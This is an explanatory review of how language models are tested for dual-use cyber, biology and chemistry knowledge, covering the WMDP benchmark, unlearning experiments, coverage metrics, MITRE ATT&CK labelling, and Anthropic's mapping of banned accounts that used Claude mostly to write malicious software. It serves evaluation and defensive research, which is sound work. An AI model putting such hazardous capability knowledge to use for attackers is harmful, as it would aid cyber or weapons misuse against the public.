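# Coverage of Dual-Use Knowledge in Evaluations of Language Models

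## Dual-use knowledge and the tests that look for it

Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that helps with legitimate work but could also help someone cause serious harm. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a good deal of it from the textbooks, papers and code in their training data. Developers and government institutes therefore test models for it, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and many publish the scores. A score's meaning depends on the task and on how much of the subject the test covered.

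Most dual-use knowledge is ordinary. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) mention anomaly detection, in which software learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. Power grid operators can use it to spot an attack, but an intruder who understands the same methods has a better chance of passing for a normal user. Their biology examples include viral vectors, which are viruses that researchers have altered to carry genetic material into cells. Much gene therapy relies on these vectors. Li and colleagues still wrote test questions about them because they judged that the general public gains little from the information and that wide access could do harm.

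Hazard varies within a topic, so topics can't be neatly sorted into dangerous and safe ones. Li and colleagues instead used three bands of knowledge: general textbook knowledge, expert knowledge closely related to weapons, and directly hazardous material. A single topic can contain all three. In chemistry, for instance, they found that questions about obtaining or making compounds ranged widely in hazard.

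Reviewing a test question by question has limited value because people disagree about which knowledge is dangerous. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on removing unwanted knowledge from models, classifies 20 of 128 cybersecurity questions from Li and colleagues' test as not concerning dangerous knowledge. That is 16%, give or take six points for a sample of this size. This is one team's opinion of another team's work, and the 20 tended to be basic questions, where disagreement is most expected.

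An experiment by Li and colleagues also shows how hard it is to separate hazardous from harmless knowledge within a model. They took Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and trained it further with a method that disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous texts while keeping it steady on other texts. Accuracy on their biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on college biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%, but introductory virology dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%, roughly the level of guessing, and computer security from 65% to 45%. The method was partly responsible, because the texts that marked what to keep came from Wikipedia and gave little indication of which virology was harmless. Li and colleagues thought a model could lose the history of weapons programmes with little effect on medicine, whereas most cybersecurity knowledge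 serves both attack and defence.

If topics are hard to sort into safe and dangerous, developers can try restricting access by user instead. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, a plain-language account of the same project, proposes giving the unrestricted model to approved security professionals and virology researchers and the restricted one to everyone else. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, has argued that a model that refuses routine biological work hampers the early detection of outbreaks, a risk it rates as equal to that of aiding misuse. SpaceXAI has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a permissive model, but its point about outbreaks is still valid.

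### Static tests, agentic tests and trials with people

In a static test, the model only answers questions. SecureBio, a non-profit that writes many of the biology tests, uses questions where the model must pick every correct statement and open questions that a grader marks against a rubric. In an agentic test, the model uses tools, such as a command line, to complete a task in a controlled environment. A trial with human participants scores people rather than the model. Some participants work with the model and others with other resources, such as an internet search, and the difference between the groups' scores is the uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, and argues that safety research should make it a core measure.

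The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, classes both static and agentic tests as benchmarks, which evaluators can automate and repeat. It puts trials with people in a separate category, "controlled studies". It also lists red-teaming, in which experts attack a model interactively, largely to probe safeguards and look for unforeseen risks, so it rarely produces a fixed set of tasks that one could count against a list.

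The three kinds of test can give quite different results for the same model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes all three for Beam, a model whose parameters anyone can download. On a static test of 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models, although four others came within a point. On an agentic task with only ten target sequences, in which the model designs DNA fragments that a laboratory could later join, Beam passed 82% of its completed attempts and ranked eleventh of the same 13.

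Reflection AI then gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. Reflection AI concluded from the low scores that neither model gives a novice material help, but the trial had no group working without a model for comparison.

The gap between answering questions and carrying out tasks has been equally clear in cybersecurity. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four open models from 2025. They answered between 61% and 71% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous cyber knowledge, but none fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Llama 4 Maverick did best on the questions but solved the fewest exercises on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, with 7, while gpt-oss-120b did worst on the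 questions and solved the most exercises, with 11. Four exercises is a small difference, and Meta gave the models only basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt. Newer models are far better at carrying out tasks. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 79.7% on CyberGym, an agentic test in which the model must reproduce known software flaws.

### The WMDP benchmark

The multiple-choice questions that Meta used came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI brought together more than twenty academic institutions, consultancies and firms to write it, at a cost of over $200,000. Most earlier tests of hazardous capability were private, so outside researchers could not check them or use them to try out remedies, and each test covered only a few narrow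 routes to harm. WMDP is public and has 3,668 questions, each with four possible answers.

Publishing such a test raises an obvious difficulty. A set of questions and answers about how to build a weapon would itself help someone build one. Li and colleagues got round this with a proxy, a thing that one measures because it moves together with the thing one cares about. They looked for knowledge that stands in one of three relations to the hazardous material:

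- A precursor is knowledge that comes earlier on the same road. Published research on making known pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to designing new ones.
- A neighbour lies close to the boundary of the hazardous material without crossing it. Li and colleagues used this relation mostly in chemistry.
- A component is one part of a harmful whole. A cyberweapon needs several parts that do different jobs, and an item can deal with one part alone.

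Academics and technical consultants in each field began with threat models, which describe how someone might carry out an attack and where a language model might help. They worked out what an attacker would need to know at each step and wrote items to test that knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked every item. The writers favoured offensive knowledge because they expected others to use the test as a guide to what should be removed from a model, and removing knowledge of biosafety rules would make a model worse for everybody.

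Domain experts then flagged anything they considered sensitive, and the team dropped it immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed each item in those subjects. Lawyers checked the whole set against U.S. export controls. In all, the team removed 122 biology questions.

Li and colleagues kept those 122 questions as a private set and used them to test whether the proxy works. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the procedure that removed its hazardous knowledge. This is decent evidence that the public biology questions track the withheld ones, but it comes from one small model and from questions that the same people wrote in the same format. Li and colleagues did not run this check for chemistry or cybersecurity.

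A low score on a proxy of this sort is easier to interpret than a high one. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker much. A model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. It may also have memorised facts from the open-access papers that many biology items came from, or used shortcuts that multiple-choice questions allow.

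The items are divided unevenly among the subjects. The table shows this division alongside the scores that Li and colleagues reported for GPT-4 and those that SpaceXAI reported for Grok 4.6 with its safeguards switched off.

| Subject | Items | Share of WMDP | GPT-4, 2024 | Grok 4.6, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 35% | 82.2% | 90.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 54% | 55.3% | 90.1% |
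| Chemistry | 408 | 11% | 64.7% | 85.3% |

An average over all the items therefore mostly reflects cybersecurity. The cybersecurity items are also unevenly spread across the stages of an attack. Li and colleagues followed a kill chain, which divides an attack into stages: finding out about the target, discovering a weakness and preparing a way to use it, breaking in, and keeping control afterwards. The second stage has 1,242 items, because they considered it the hardest part of an attack and the one where models might help most, while the first stage has 20.

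Defenders also describe attacks in finer detail than stages allow, using terms from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of observed attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. A *tactic* is an attacker's aim, such as getting a first foothold in a network. A *technique* is a general way of reaching that aim, such as phishing (sending deceptive messages). A *sub-technique* is a narrower form of a technique, such as phishing with a link or phishing with an attachment. A *procedure* is one observed instance, such as the message a particular group sent in a particular campaign. A test item about deceptive links covers a tactic, a technique and a sub-technique, but it does not cover phishing with attachments.

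### What a WMDP score means in 2026

WMDP is now mainly a historical starting point. In 2024, GPT-4, which Li and colleagues included as an upper bound, answered just over half of the cybersecurity items correctly. Two years later, Grok 4.6 answers nine in ten correctly. Small changes in scores this high mean little. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, the chemistry score fell from 87.3% to 85.3%, a difference of eight questions out of 408 that could easily be chance. The cybersecurity score rose from 83.2% to 90.1%, which is too large a change to attribute to chance.

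Cheaper models can still improve on the chemistry items. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that a small Amazon model scored 71%, compared with 66% for the company's earlier Nova Premier. The test can therefore still distinguish weaker models, but for the best ones it is approaching saturation, where scores are too high to tell models apart.

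In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research institute RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that places the difficulty of items and the ability of test takers on one scale. They found that many of the biology tasks they examined also no longer provide information about what new models can do. A harder group of tasks still does, and recent gains have been concentrated in that group, among tasks that in theory matter most for real risk. Scores on an old test that every model passes can therefore hide progress on harder tasks. WMDP's questions are also fixed, as Li and colleagues acknowledged, while the threats keep changing.

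A high score does not show how much of the field a test covers, and newer, harder items would not by themselves change that. Grok 4.6 answered roughly 3,280 of WMDP's 3,668 items correctly, but those items include only what a group of experts thought of, considered worth asking and felt able to publish. Li and colleagues chose their areas of biology knowing that they could not list every dual-use area in public. Meta, which added three sets of hacking tasks to the WMDP questions, wrote that its cyber tests still under-represent cloud systems and the coordination of long attacks. A model could score 90% whether it had no knowledge of these two areas or a great deal.

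## What coverage means

People who test language models use "coverage" for at least three quantities. Each requires a list to count against, such as a catalogue of attack techniques or a syllabus of biological topics. Here, "denominator" means the list, "entry" means one line of it, and "item" means a question or task in the test.

*Test coverage* is the share of entries on the list that at least one test item addresses. It depends only on the test and the list, so anyone can calculate it before a model is tested. *Model coverage* is the share of the tested entries on which a model meets a stated standard, such as 80% of answers correct. *Spread* is how evenly the items are distributed across the entries. An overall score depends heavily on spread, because an entry with fifty items counts fifty times as much as an entry with one.

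An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose a list has ten entries and three tests have 100 items each. A model passes an entry if it gets at least 80% of that entry's items right.

| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of items | 91 on one entry, 1 on each of the other nine | 50 on each of two entries | 10 on each entry |
| Test coverage | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
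| Correct answers | 91 on the large entry, none elsewhere | 45 on each entry | 9 on each of six entries, 1 on each of four |
| Model coverage | 1 of 10 | 2 of 2 | 6 of 10 |
| Overall score | 91% | 90% | 58% |

Tests A and B give almost the same score. In Test A, the model fails nine out of ten entries, while in Test B, it passes every entry tested but eight are left untested. The model in Test C has the lowest score, although it passed three times as many entries as the one in Test B. Test A's results also depend heavily on chance because it uses single items, and a model that knows nothing has a one-in-four chance of getting a four-option question right.

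It is not always clear which quantity a published figure measures. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), a study of AI agents attacking a practice network, defines "technique coverage" as the fraction of the 14 technique categories planted in the network that the agent confirmed, with records from its tools as proof. This is model coverage, and its denominator depends on what the builders put into one network, so an agent could reach 100% on a network that contained only a small part of ATT&CK.

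### Content validity and construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem before language models existed, because they wanted to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They call such a thing a construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the construct. Content validity is narrower and concerns whether the tasks represent every important aspect of the construct. The alternative is a test of "only an easily measurable subset" (*Measurement Without Validity*, 2026). High test coverage is some evidence of content validity, but only if the list it is measured against is good, because a test can touch every entry of a list that leaves out half the subject.

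Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that content validity is one part of construct validity, and that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test. On WMDP, for instance, a low score supports a firmer conclusion about a model than a high one does.

Messick named two main threats to validity. *Construct underrepresentation* means that a test misses important parts of the construct. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that something other than the construct affects the scores. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a model can solve some tests on genetic sequences from simple statistics, such as sequence length, which raises its score. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of benchmarks require a structured answer format, which can lower the score of a model that knows the answer. Covering more entries helps with underrepresentation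 but doesn't remove shortcuts or awkward formats.

Messick also separated relevance from representativeness. Every task may belong to the subject while the set as a whole represents it unevenly. Expert checks of single items, such as WMDP's, can catch irrelevant or faulty questions but would not reveal how unevenly the items are spread over the stages of an attack. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can also give the same result every time and still systematically under-cover its subject.

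One way to find gaps in coverage is to hold a capability fixed and vary one facet of it. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which presents a tool for searching existing benchmarks, gives the example of writing code in different programming languages. Which facets matter depends on who is using the test. A bank and a power company, for example, would reasonably want a test of cyber knowledge to cover different things.

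Many benchmark makers choose items in ways that make good content validity unlikely. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. In 12% of them, all the items were chosen by convenience sampling, which means using data that is easy to get. Another 27% used convenience sampling for some items. Only 17% included any items drawn at random from a defined set of possible tasks. Just over half included evidence of construct validity.

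Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on it would not predict how a model copes with larger numbers. The review's percentages are rough, because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The percentages also describe benchmarks in general rather than dual-use ones in particular. But WMDP's writers made a similar choice when they took many biology questions from open-access papers, which are easier to get than the rest of the literature.

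Agentic tests are hard to make both deep and broad. Messick noted that long performance tasks leave time for only a few of them, so testers learn a lot about those tasks and little about the rest of the subject. Meta's ten practice machines are an example. *ABC-Bench* (2026), an agentic biology test, recommends that developers aim for diversity across benchmarks collectively. Under this approach, a single test can have low coverage, but someone has to measure the coverage of the whole set.

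### Counting benchmark questions against the EU's list

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) did such a count in *Bench-2-CoP* for six well-known benchmarks, using a list from the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. The list has 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and 9 propensities, which are tendencies such as stating falsehoods as fact.

The researchers reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to choose the benchmarks. They picked five that these companies used and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions, 59% of them from MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

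A team of researchers labelled 597 of the questions by hand and compared their labels with those of three language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels matched the human labels most closely, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini then labelled the whole collection. A question could have several labels.

| Entry in the Code's list | Type | Questions |
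|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | Propensity | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | 56,249 |
| Processing several media, such as text and images | Capability | 9,502 |
| Long-horizon planning | Capability | 851 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Capability | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | Capability | 17 |
| Autonomy | Capability | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | Capability | 0 |
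| Self-replication and self-improvement | Capability | 0 |
| Automated AI research | Capability | 0 |

Test coverage is 77% because ten of the 13 capabilities have at least one question, but the questions are spread very unevenly. Only 48 are on offensive cyber or weapons-related capabilities, about one in every 4,000. The largest count, 9,502 questions on several media, is mostly spurious, as Prandi and colleagues acknowledge, because most of those questions are plain text that refers to something visual.

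Grouping entries can make the gaps look smaller. Prandi and colleagues also sorted the entries under four broad risks. The cyber offence group has 1,595 questions, but 1,353 of them come from "lawlessness", a tendency to suggest or assist illegal acts, and only 31 come from offensive cyber capabilities.

The hand-labelled sample provides the least support for the smallest counts. If cyber questions are as rare as Gemini's labels imply, a sample of 597 would most likely contain none, so it can't show how well Gemini recognises them. Prandi and colleagues argue that the gaps are too large for labelling errors to matter, which is probably right for these six benchmarks.

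The choice of benchmarks is a bigger limitation. Prandi and colleagues' own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio's tests, but the six benchmarks include neither those tests nor WMDP, which came out a year earlier. The counts are good evidence that popular general benchmarks contain little about hacking or weapons, but they don't support Prandi and colleagues' wider claim that developers lack established ways to test for these risks.

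### Security products and ATT&CK coverage

Security companies already advertise coverage figures, and their experience is a warning. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, studied products that look for signs of an attack on laptops and servers. These products rely largely on rules. Each rule describes a pattern of activity, and the vendor's analysts label it with one or more ATT&CK techniques. A product's coverage is the share of techniques that have at least one rule, like test coverage with rules in place of test items.

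Virkud and colleagues found that at least 19 vendors had used ATT&CK in their marketing. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

Virkud and colleagues collected the rules of three commercial products in October 2022 and measured their coverage of version 11 of ATT&CK, which had 191 techniques (the number changes between versions). Many of the rules have a severity score, which reflects the damage an attack could do, or a risk score, which combines severity with confidence that an alert is genuine. Virkud and colleagues recalculated coverage using only the rules with high scores.

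| Product | Rules | Techniques with a rule | Coverage | High-risk rules only | High-severity rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | no risk scores | 46% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% | no severity scores |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% | 26% |

About half of Splunk's and Elastic's coverage therefore came from rules that the vendors rated as low or medium risk. Carbon Black lost much less coverage under the severity filter, and the effect a risk filter would have had on it is unknown.

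The choice of list makes just as much difference. The same rules reach 13 or 14 of ATT&CK's 14 tactics, the broad aims of attackers, so a vendor could truthfully report coverage of 93% or more. The number of rules per technique also varied widely. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, while roughly a tenth of techniques had only one rule.

Fifty-three techniques, or 28% of the list, had no rule in any of the three products. Three researchers read ATT&CK's descriptions of these techniques to work out why, and some techniques had more than one reason:

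- For 21 techniques, the known detection methods work poorly, for instance because they raise too many false alarms.
- Thirteen techniques target systems other than the machines that the product monitors.
- Nine depend on which software the customer uses, and for another nine ATT&CK's advice on detection was too vague to turn into a rule.
- Eight take place on platforms outside the victim's control, such as an attacker learning about a company from social media.

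A few others involved matters such as hardware or removable drives, and there was no apparent reason for two. A vendor that insisted on full coverage might therefore have to add bad rules. A fourth set of rules, the crowdsourced Sigma, reached 79%, but its coverage also dropped once Virkud and colleagues removed the less critical rules.

The labels were inconsistent across products. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as a piece of malware or a hacking group, that appeared in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of these, no two products shared a technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one threat. The three products' rules for the hacking group FIN7 had 14 technique labels in total, none of which appeared in more than one product.

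Some of this is expected, because a hacking group does many things and vendors may look for different ones. But Splunk and Elastic also gave different labels to nearly identical rules for suspicious use of the same network lookup tool. Elastic's label implied that the attacker was communicating with a machine to control it, while Splunk's implied data theft, and both were reasonable readings of ATT&CK.

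MITRE's guidelines warn users not to treat the catalogue as a checklist, ticking off each technique they cover. A MITRE staff member told Virkud and colleagues that variety in the labels could be a good thing. That may be true for analysts who use the labels to understand an alert, but the variety is a serious problem for anyone who wants to add up the labels.

### Different ways of performing one technique

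A rule detects particular activity, but a technique is a general description that fits many activities, so one rule can earn a vendor credit for a whole technique even if attackers have several other ways to perform it. MITRE has since proposed a finer count. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) defines an *implementation* as a behaviourally distinct way of carrying out a technique. An implementation is more specific than a technique but less specific than a procedure, since it leaves out incidental details such as which group used which tool. For example, an attacker who wants Windows to run a program at a set time can create the scheduled task with a script, with a typed command or by editing the system's settings directly, and defenders have different opportunities to detect each method.

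*Implementation coverage* is the share of a technique's known implementations that a set of rules can detect. In Feffer's example, a technique has eight implementations and the rules detect two, so its coverage is 2/8. Security teams often chart coverage by colouring a technique green once they have a rule for it, so a technique with 2/8 coverage could look the same as one with 8/8. Feffer measures detection quality separately, by how hard a signal is for attackers to avoid and how well it distinguishes attacks from normal activity.

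The denominator still counts only the implementations people have found so far. MITRE built its catalogue of implementations from ATT&CK's examples and a public collection of attack simulations, using a language model to break the material into steps. If someone discovered two more ways to perform the technique, coverage would fall from 2/8 to 2/10 without any change to the rules.

### What carries over to tests of models

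Tests of models also get credit for covering a technique when they include a single question about it, although that question may concern only one of many ways to perform the technique. If professional analysts label near-identical rules differently, two teams that sort the same test questions by ATT&CK technique could well report different coverage. Easy or harmless questions can inflate a test's coverage figure, just as low-risk rules inflated the vendors' figures.

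The vendors' reasons for leaving techniques out mostly don't apply to tests of language models. A tester can easily write a question about an attacker reading social media, which a product on a laptop can't detect. False alarms aren't a concern for testers either. The figure of 48% to 55% therefore doesn't show how much a good test of a model could cover. Test writers have other reasons for leaving gaps, above all the risk of publishing something dangerous.

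A single item may also reveal more about a model than a single rule does about a product. A rule detects only what matches its pattern, but a model that answers one question about a technique correctly may well know related things, because it learned from texts that discuss them together. According to Messick, how far testers can generalise from the tested tasks depends on how strongly performance on them correlates with performance on other tasks in the subject. Testers would have to measure that correlation, which could be weak for dual-use knowledge where developers have removed some topics from a model but left related ones.

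Partial coverage also has different implications for attack and defence. A defender who detects only two of eight implementations misses the other six, while an attacker who knows two may need only one. Low coverage is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than that a security product is inadequate, at least when the entries are alternative ways to reach the same goal. When an attack needs every entry, as with successive stages, a single gap can matter a great deal.

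### Whether every entry should count equally

Calculating a coverage percentage requires deciding how much weight to give each entry. The simplest method is to weight all entries equally. Anyone can repeat the calculation, it needs no data on real attacks, and nobody can adjust the weights to make a product or model look better. But entries differ greatly in importance, and the weight of each part of the subject depends on how finely the list divides it. Splitting one entry into three triples the weight of that part.

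An average over all items is also weighted, because each entry counts in proportion to its number of items. Sometimes the weighting is deliberate, as in WMDP, which favours one stage of an attack.

Weighting techniques by frequency emphasises those that attackers use most. *Top ATT&CK Techniques*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, argues that defenders need priorities because defending against every technique is "simply not practical". The Center and several companies analysed more than a million security events to see which techniques occur in practice. The most common in the Center's *Sightings Ecosystem v2.0.0* (2024) was the use of command and scripting tools. The argument for weighting tests of models this way would be that help with a common technique is useful to more attackers.

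Frequency data have large gaps, however. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* combined 22 public sources from 2022 and 2023, and 36% of techniques and 85% of sub-techniques appeared in none of them. Attackers may rarely use these, or defenders may rarely notice or report them. In either case, weighting techniques by their frequency in these sources would give more than a third of them a weight of zero.

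The rankings also differ. Cyentia's three most frequent techniques were the use of command and scripting tools and two ways of finding out about a computer's users and accounts, neither of which is in the Center's top fifteen. Weighting by frequency is a bigger problem in biology and chemistry, where large deliberate attacks are so rare that the events testers fear most would get almost no weight.

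Weighting by severity accounts for rare disasters but depends on expert judgement, and experts may disagree about how severe a technique is. Virkud and colleagues found that risk scores varied widely among rules for the same technique, even within one product, so a single severity weight per technique would hide that variation.

Designers of medical exams have long combined frequency and severity. *The pearls and pitfalls of setting high-quality multiple choice questions* recommends multiplying how often a condition occurs by its effect on health, and setting the number of questions in proportion to the result. *Practice analysis of junior doctors in Ethiopia* instead added a frequency rating from 1 to 5 to an importance rating from 1 to 3.

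Whether frequency and importance are added or multiplied can change which topic takes priority. Suppose one topic has a frequency of 5 and an importance of 1, and another has a frequency of 2 and an importance of 3. The first topic ranks higher if the scores are added (6 to 5), but the second ranks higher if they are multiplied (6 to 5).

Defenders' weights need particular care because some suit only defence. The Center's ranking combines three attributes. Prevalence is how often attackers use a technique over a period, according to Microsoft's account of the method. A choke point is a technique where many others converge or diverge. Actionability is the opportunity to detect or prevent a technique with publicly known measures. MITRE Engenuity and Picus Security note that techniques with more known defences get more weight, which makes sense for a company deciding what to fix first. In a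 test of what a model could help an attacker do, this rule would give the least weight to the techniques that defenders are least able to stop.

Following Messick, testers can also judge a task's importance by what people in a field actually do or by what distinguishes its experts. A test based on attackers' daily routine would contain many easy tasks, while one based on expertise would contain mostly hard ones, so a model could do well on the first and badly on the second. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of an ability separately. If testers publish results for each entry, readers can apply the weights that suit their purpose.

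## MITRE's catalogue as a list of attacker behaviour

ATT&CK is the obvious list to use for measuring a cyber test's coverage. It is public, free and detailed, and several benchmarks already label their items with its techniques. But MITRE built it for defenders, and usually adds a behaviour only after someone has used it in an attack and that attack has been described publicly.

### How a behaviour gets an entry

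According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, MITRE began the catalogue in 2013 for a research project on detecting intruders already inside a network. The project needed a record of how "advanced persistent threats", meaning well-resourced groups that stay in a network for a long time, behaved on Windows systems. ATT&CK now has three parts: Enterprise, for company networks and cloud services; Mobile, for phones; and ICS, for the industrial control systems that run plants and utilities. The counts below are for Enterprise unless another part is mentioned.

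MITRE's staff extract recurring behaviours mostly from public threat intelligence and incident reports. They also use published research on new techniques that closely resemble what attackers commonly do, because attackers often adopt new techniques quickly. In *MITRE ATT&CK*, Strom, Applebaum and colleagues credit this grounding in evidence for much of the catalogue's standing among security teams. This grounding also makes ATT&CK a useful complement to WMDP, whose writers started from their own ideas of how an attack might go.

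The drawback is that a behaviour is listed only after a defender notices it, the victim or a security company publishes an account, and MITRE's staff read it. MITRE admits that it "can only get to so much" of the reporting. Attacks that nobody noticed, or that the victim kept quiet about, add nothing to the list. Methods that nobody has tried yet are mostly missing too, which is a problem for tests of language models because a model might contribute a new method.

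MITRE's release notes show some past gaps in the catalogue. *Updates* (2024), the notes for April 2024, mentions new material on criminals and "underreported threat groups", and MITRE was still improving its coverage of criminals that October. MITRE also asks outside contributors for Mac and Linux material in particular.

In April 2026, MITRE added a technique called *Query Public AI Services* in version 19 of its catalogue. It describes attackers asking a chatbot for information about a target, such as how a company is organised. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques: Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists two references for the technique. One is a Microsoft report from February 2024, so the entry came more than two years after a public report. Before version 19, the catalogue already covered the subject in part, with an entry for obtaining AI tools.

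MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) gives a reason to expect such delays: much of this activity happens where the target can't see it, and so can't report it. The same is true of planning an attack or writing malicious software, which people may well want a model's help with.

Entries for behaviour aimed at people were also added late. Before version 19, ATT&CK had an entry for phishing but no general one for social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away access or information. The Center lists social engineering among that version's additions, along with a technique for generating content such as fake documents and voices.

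### The list keeps changing

MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year, and the list mostly grows. MITRE (2021) counted 185 techniques in version 9, and version 20 has almost a quarter more.

| Version | Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | April 2021 | 14 | 185 | 367 |
| 11 | April 2022 | 14 | 191 | 386 |
| 18 | October 2025 | 14 | 216 | 475 |
| 19 | April 2026 | 15 | 222 | 475 |
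| 20 | October 2026 | 15 | 227 | 479 |

A product's coverage percentage can therefore fall even if its rules stay the same. Carbon Black's rules, for example, covered 105 of the 191 techniques in version 11, or 55%. If all 105 techniques had survived unchanged into version 20, the same rules would cover 105 of 227 techniques, or 46%. The coverage of a language model test would fall in the same way if nobody updated its items.

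In practice the 105 would change as well, because MITRE reorganises existing entries when it adds new ones. MITRE's *Updates* (2022) include two small examples from version 11. MITRE turned one sub-technique, about a type of settings file on Apple computers, into a full technique. It also merged two sub-techniques that differed only in whether they applied to Linux. A test with an item for each of those two would then cover one fewer sub-technique, even though its items had not changed.

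The industrial part of the catalogue changed more in version 19, when MITRE introduced sub-techniques there. Nine techniques became sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). For example, Default Credentials and Hardcoded Credentials were separate techniques in version 18 and are now sub-techniques of a new one called Insecure Credentials. A test with one item on default passwords therefore went from covering one of two techniques to covering the only one. Its lack of an item on hardcoded credentials now shows only if sub-techniques are counted. The number of industrial techniques fell from 83 to 79, but the list as a whole grew because it gained 18 sub-techniques.

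Entries can also come back. In version 20, MITRE restored a mobile technique that had last appeared in version 11.

The biggest change for Enterprise came in version 19, when MITRE split Defense Evasion, the tactic for avoiding or disabling defences, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study site for security exams, lists 31 techniques under Stealth and 18 under Defense Impairment in version 20. A vendor whose rules reached 13 of the 14 old tactics, including Defense Evasion, could claim 93% coverage. That figure stays at 93% (14 of 15) if the rules reach both new tactics, but falls to 87% (13 of 15) if they reach only one.

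Old labels can also change meaning without anyone editing them. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* points out that Stealth kept the identifier of Defense Evasion but covers fewer behaviours. A test item about switching off a security program that was filed under the old identifier would now count as Stealth, although it belongs under Defense Impairment. Elastic avoids this by making users relabel their own rules. Its *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that Elastic's software no longer offers tactics and techniques from version 18 or earlier when a user creates or edits a rule.

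Totals are a poor guide to how much ATT&CK has changed between versions. Versions 18 and 19 both have 475 sub-techniques, yet the Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists several new ones in version 19, so a similar number must have been removed. The Center (2025) warns that work based on an old version becomes outdated, and its ATT&CK Sync tool lists the differences between any two versions. But when an entry has been split in two, someone still has to reread each test item and decide where it belongs, and analysts who label detection rules often disagree about such decisions.

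Even within one version, the total depends on how techniques are counted, because a technique that serves several aims appears under several tactics. Valid Accounts (logging in with a real user's credentials) is listed under at least four: Initial Access, Persistence, Privilege Escalation and Stealth. MITRE's total of 227 includes it once, but a tester who adds up each tactic's techniques would count it four times or more. A coverage figure therefore needs to come with the version, the part of ATT&CK and the level it was counted at.

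### What people asked Claude for

Defenders mostly see what happens on their own networks, while a model's developer sees what people ask the model to do. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used ATT&CK to analyse 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised each account's activity, extracted the behaviours from each summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, which covered all 14 tactics.

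The 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues chose them because enough was known about their activities to match them to ATT&CK, so people who revealed little are probably under-represented. People whom Anthropic never caught, or who used another company's model, are missing. An observation records what someone used Claude for, whether or not it led to an attack.

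The most common technique was Develop Capabilities, which 574 accounts (69%) used, nearly all of them to write malicious software. An attacker does this before touching the victim's network, so victims rarely see it. In the Center's data on real attacks, by contrast, the most common technique was the use of command and scripting tools.

Some techniques that are common in real attacks, such as tampering with cloud systems, rarely appeared in Anthropic's sample. The reason is unclear. Attackers may already have good tools for these techniques, or Claude may have refused to help with them.

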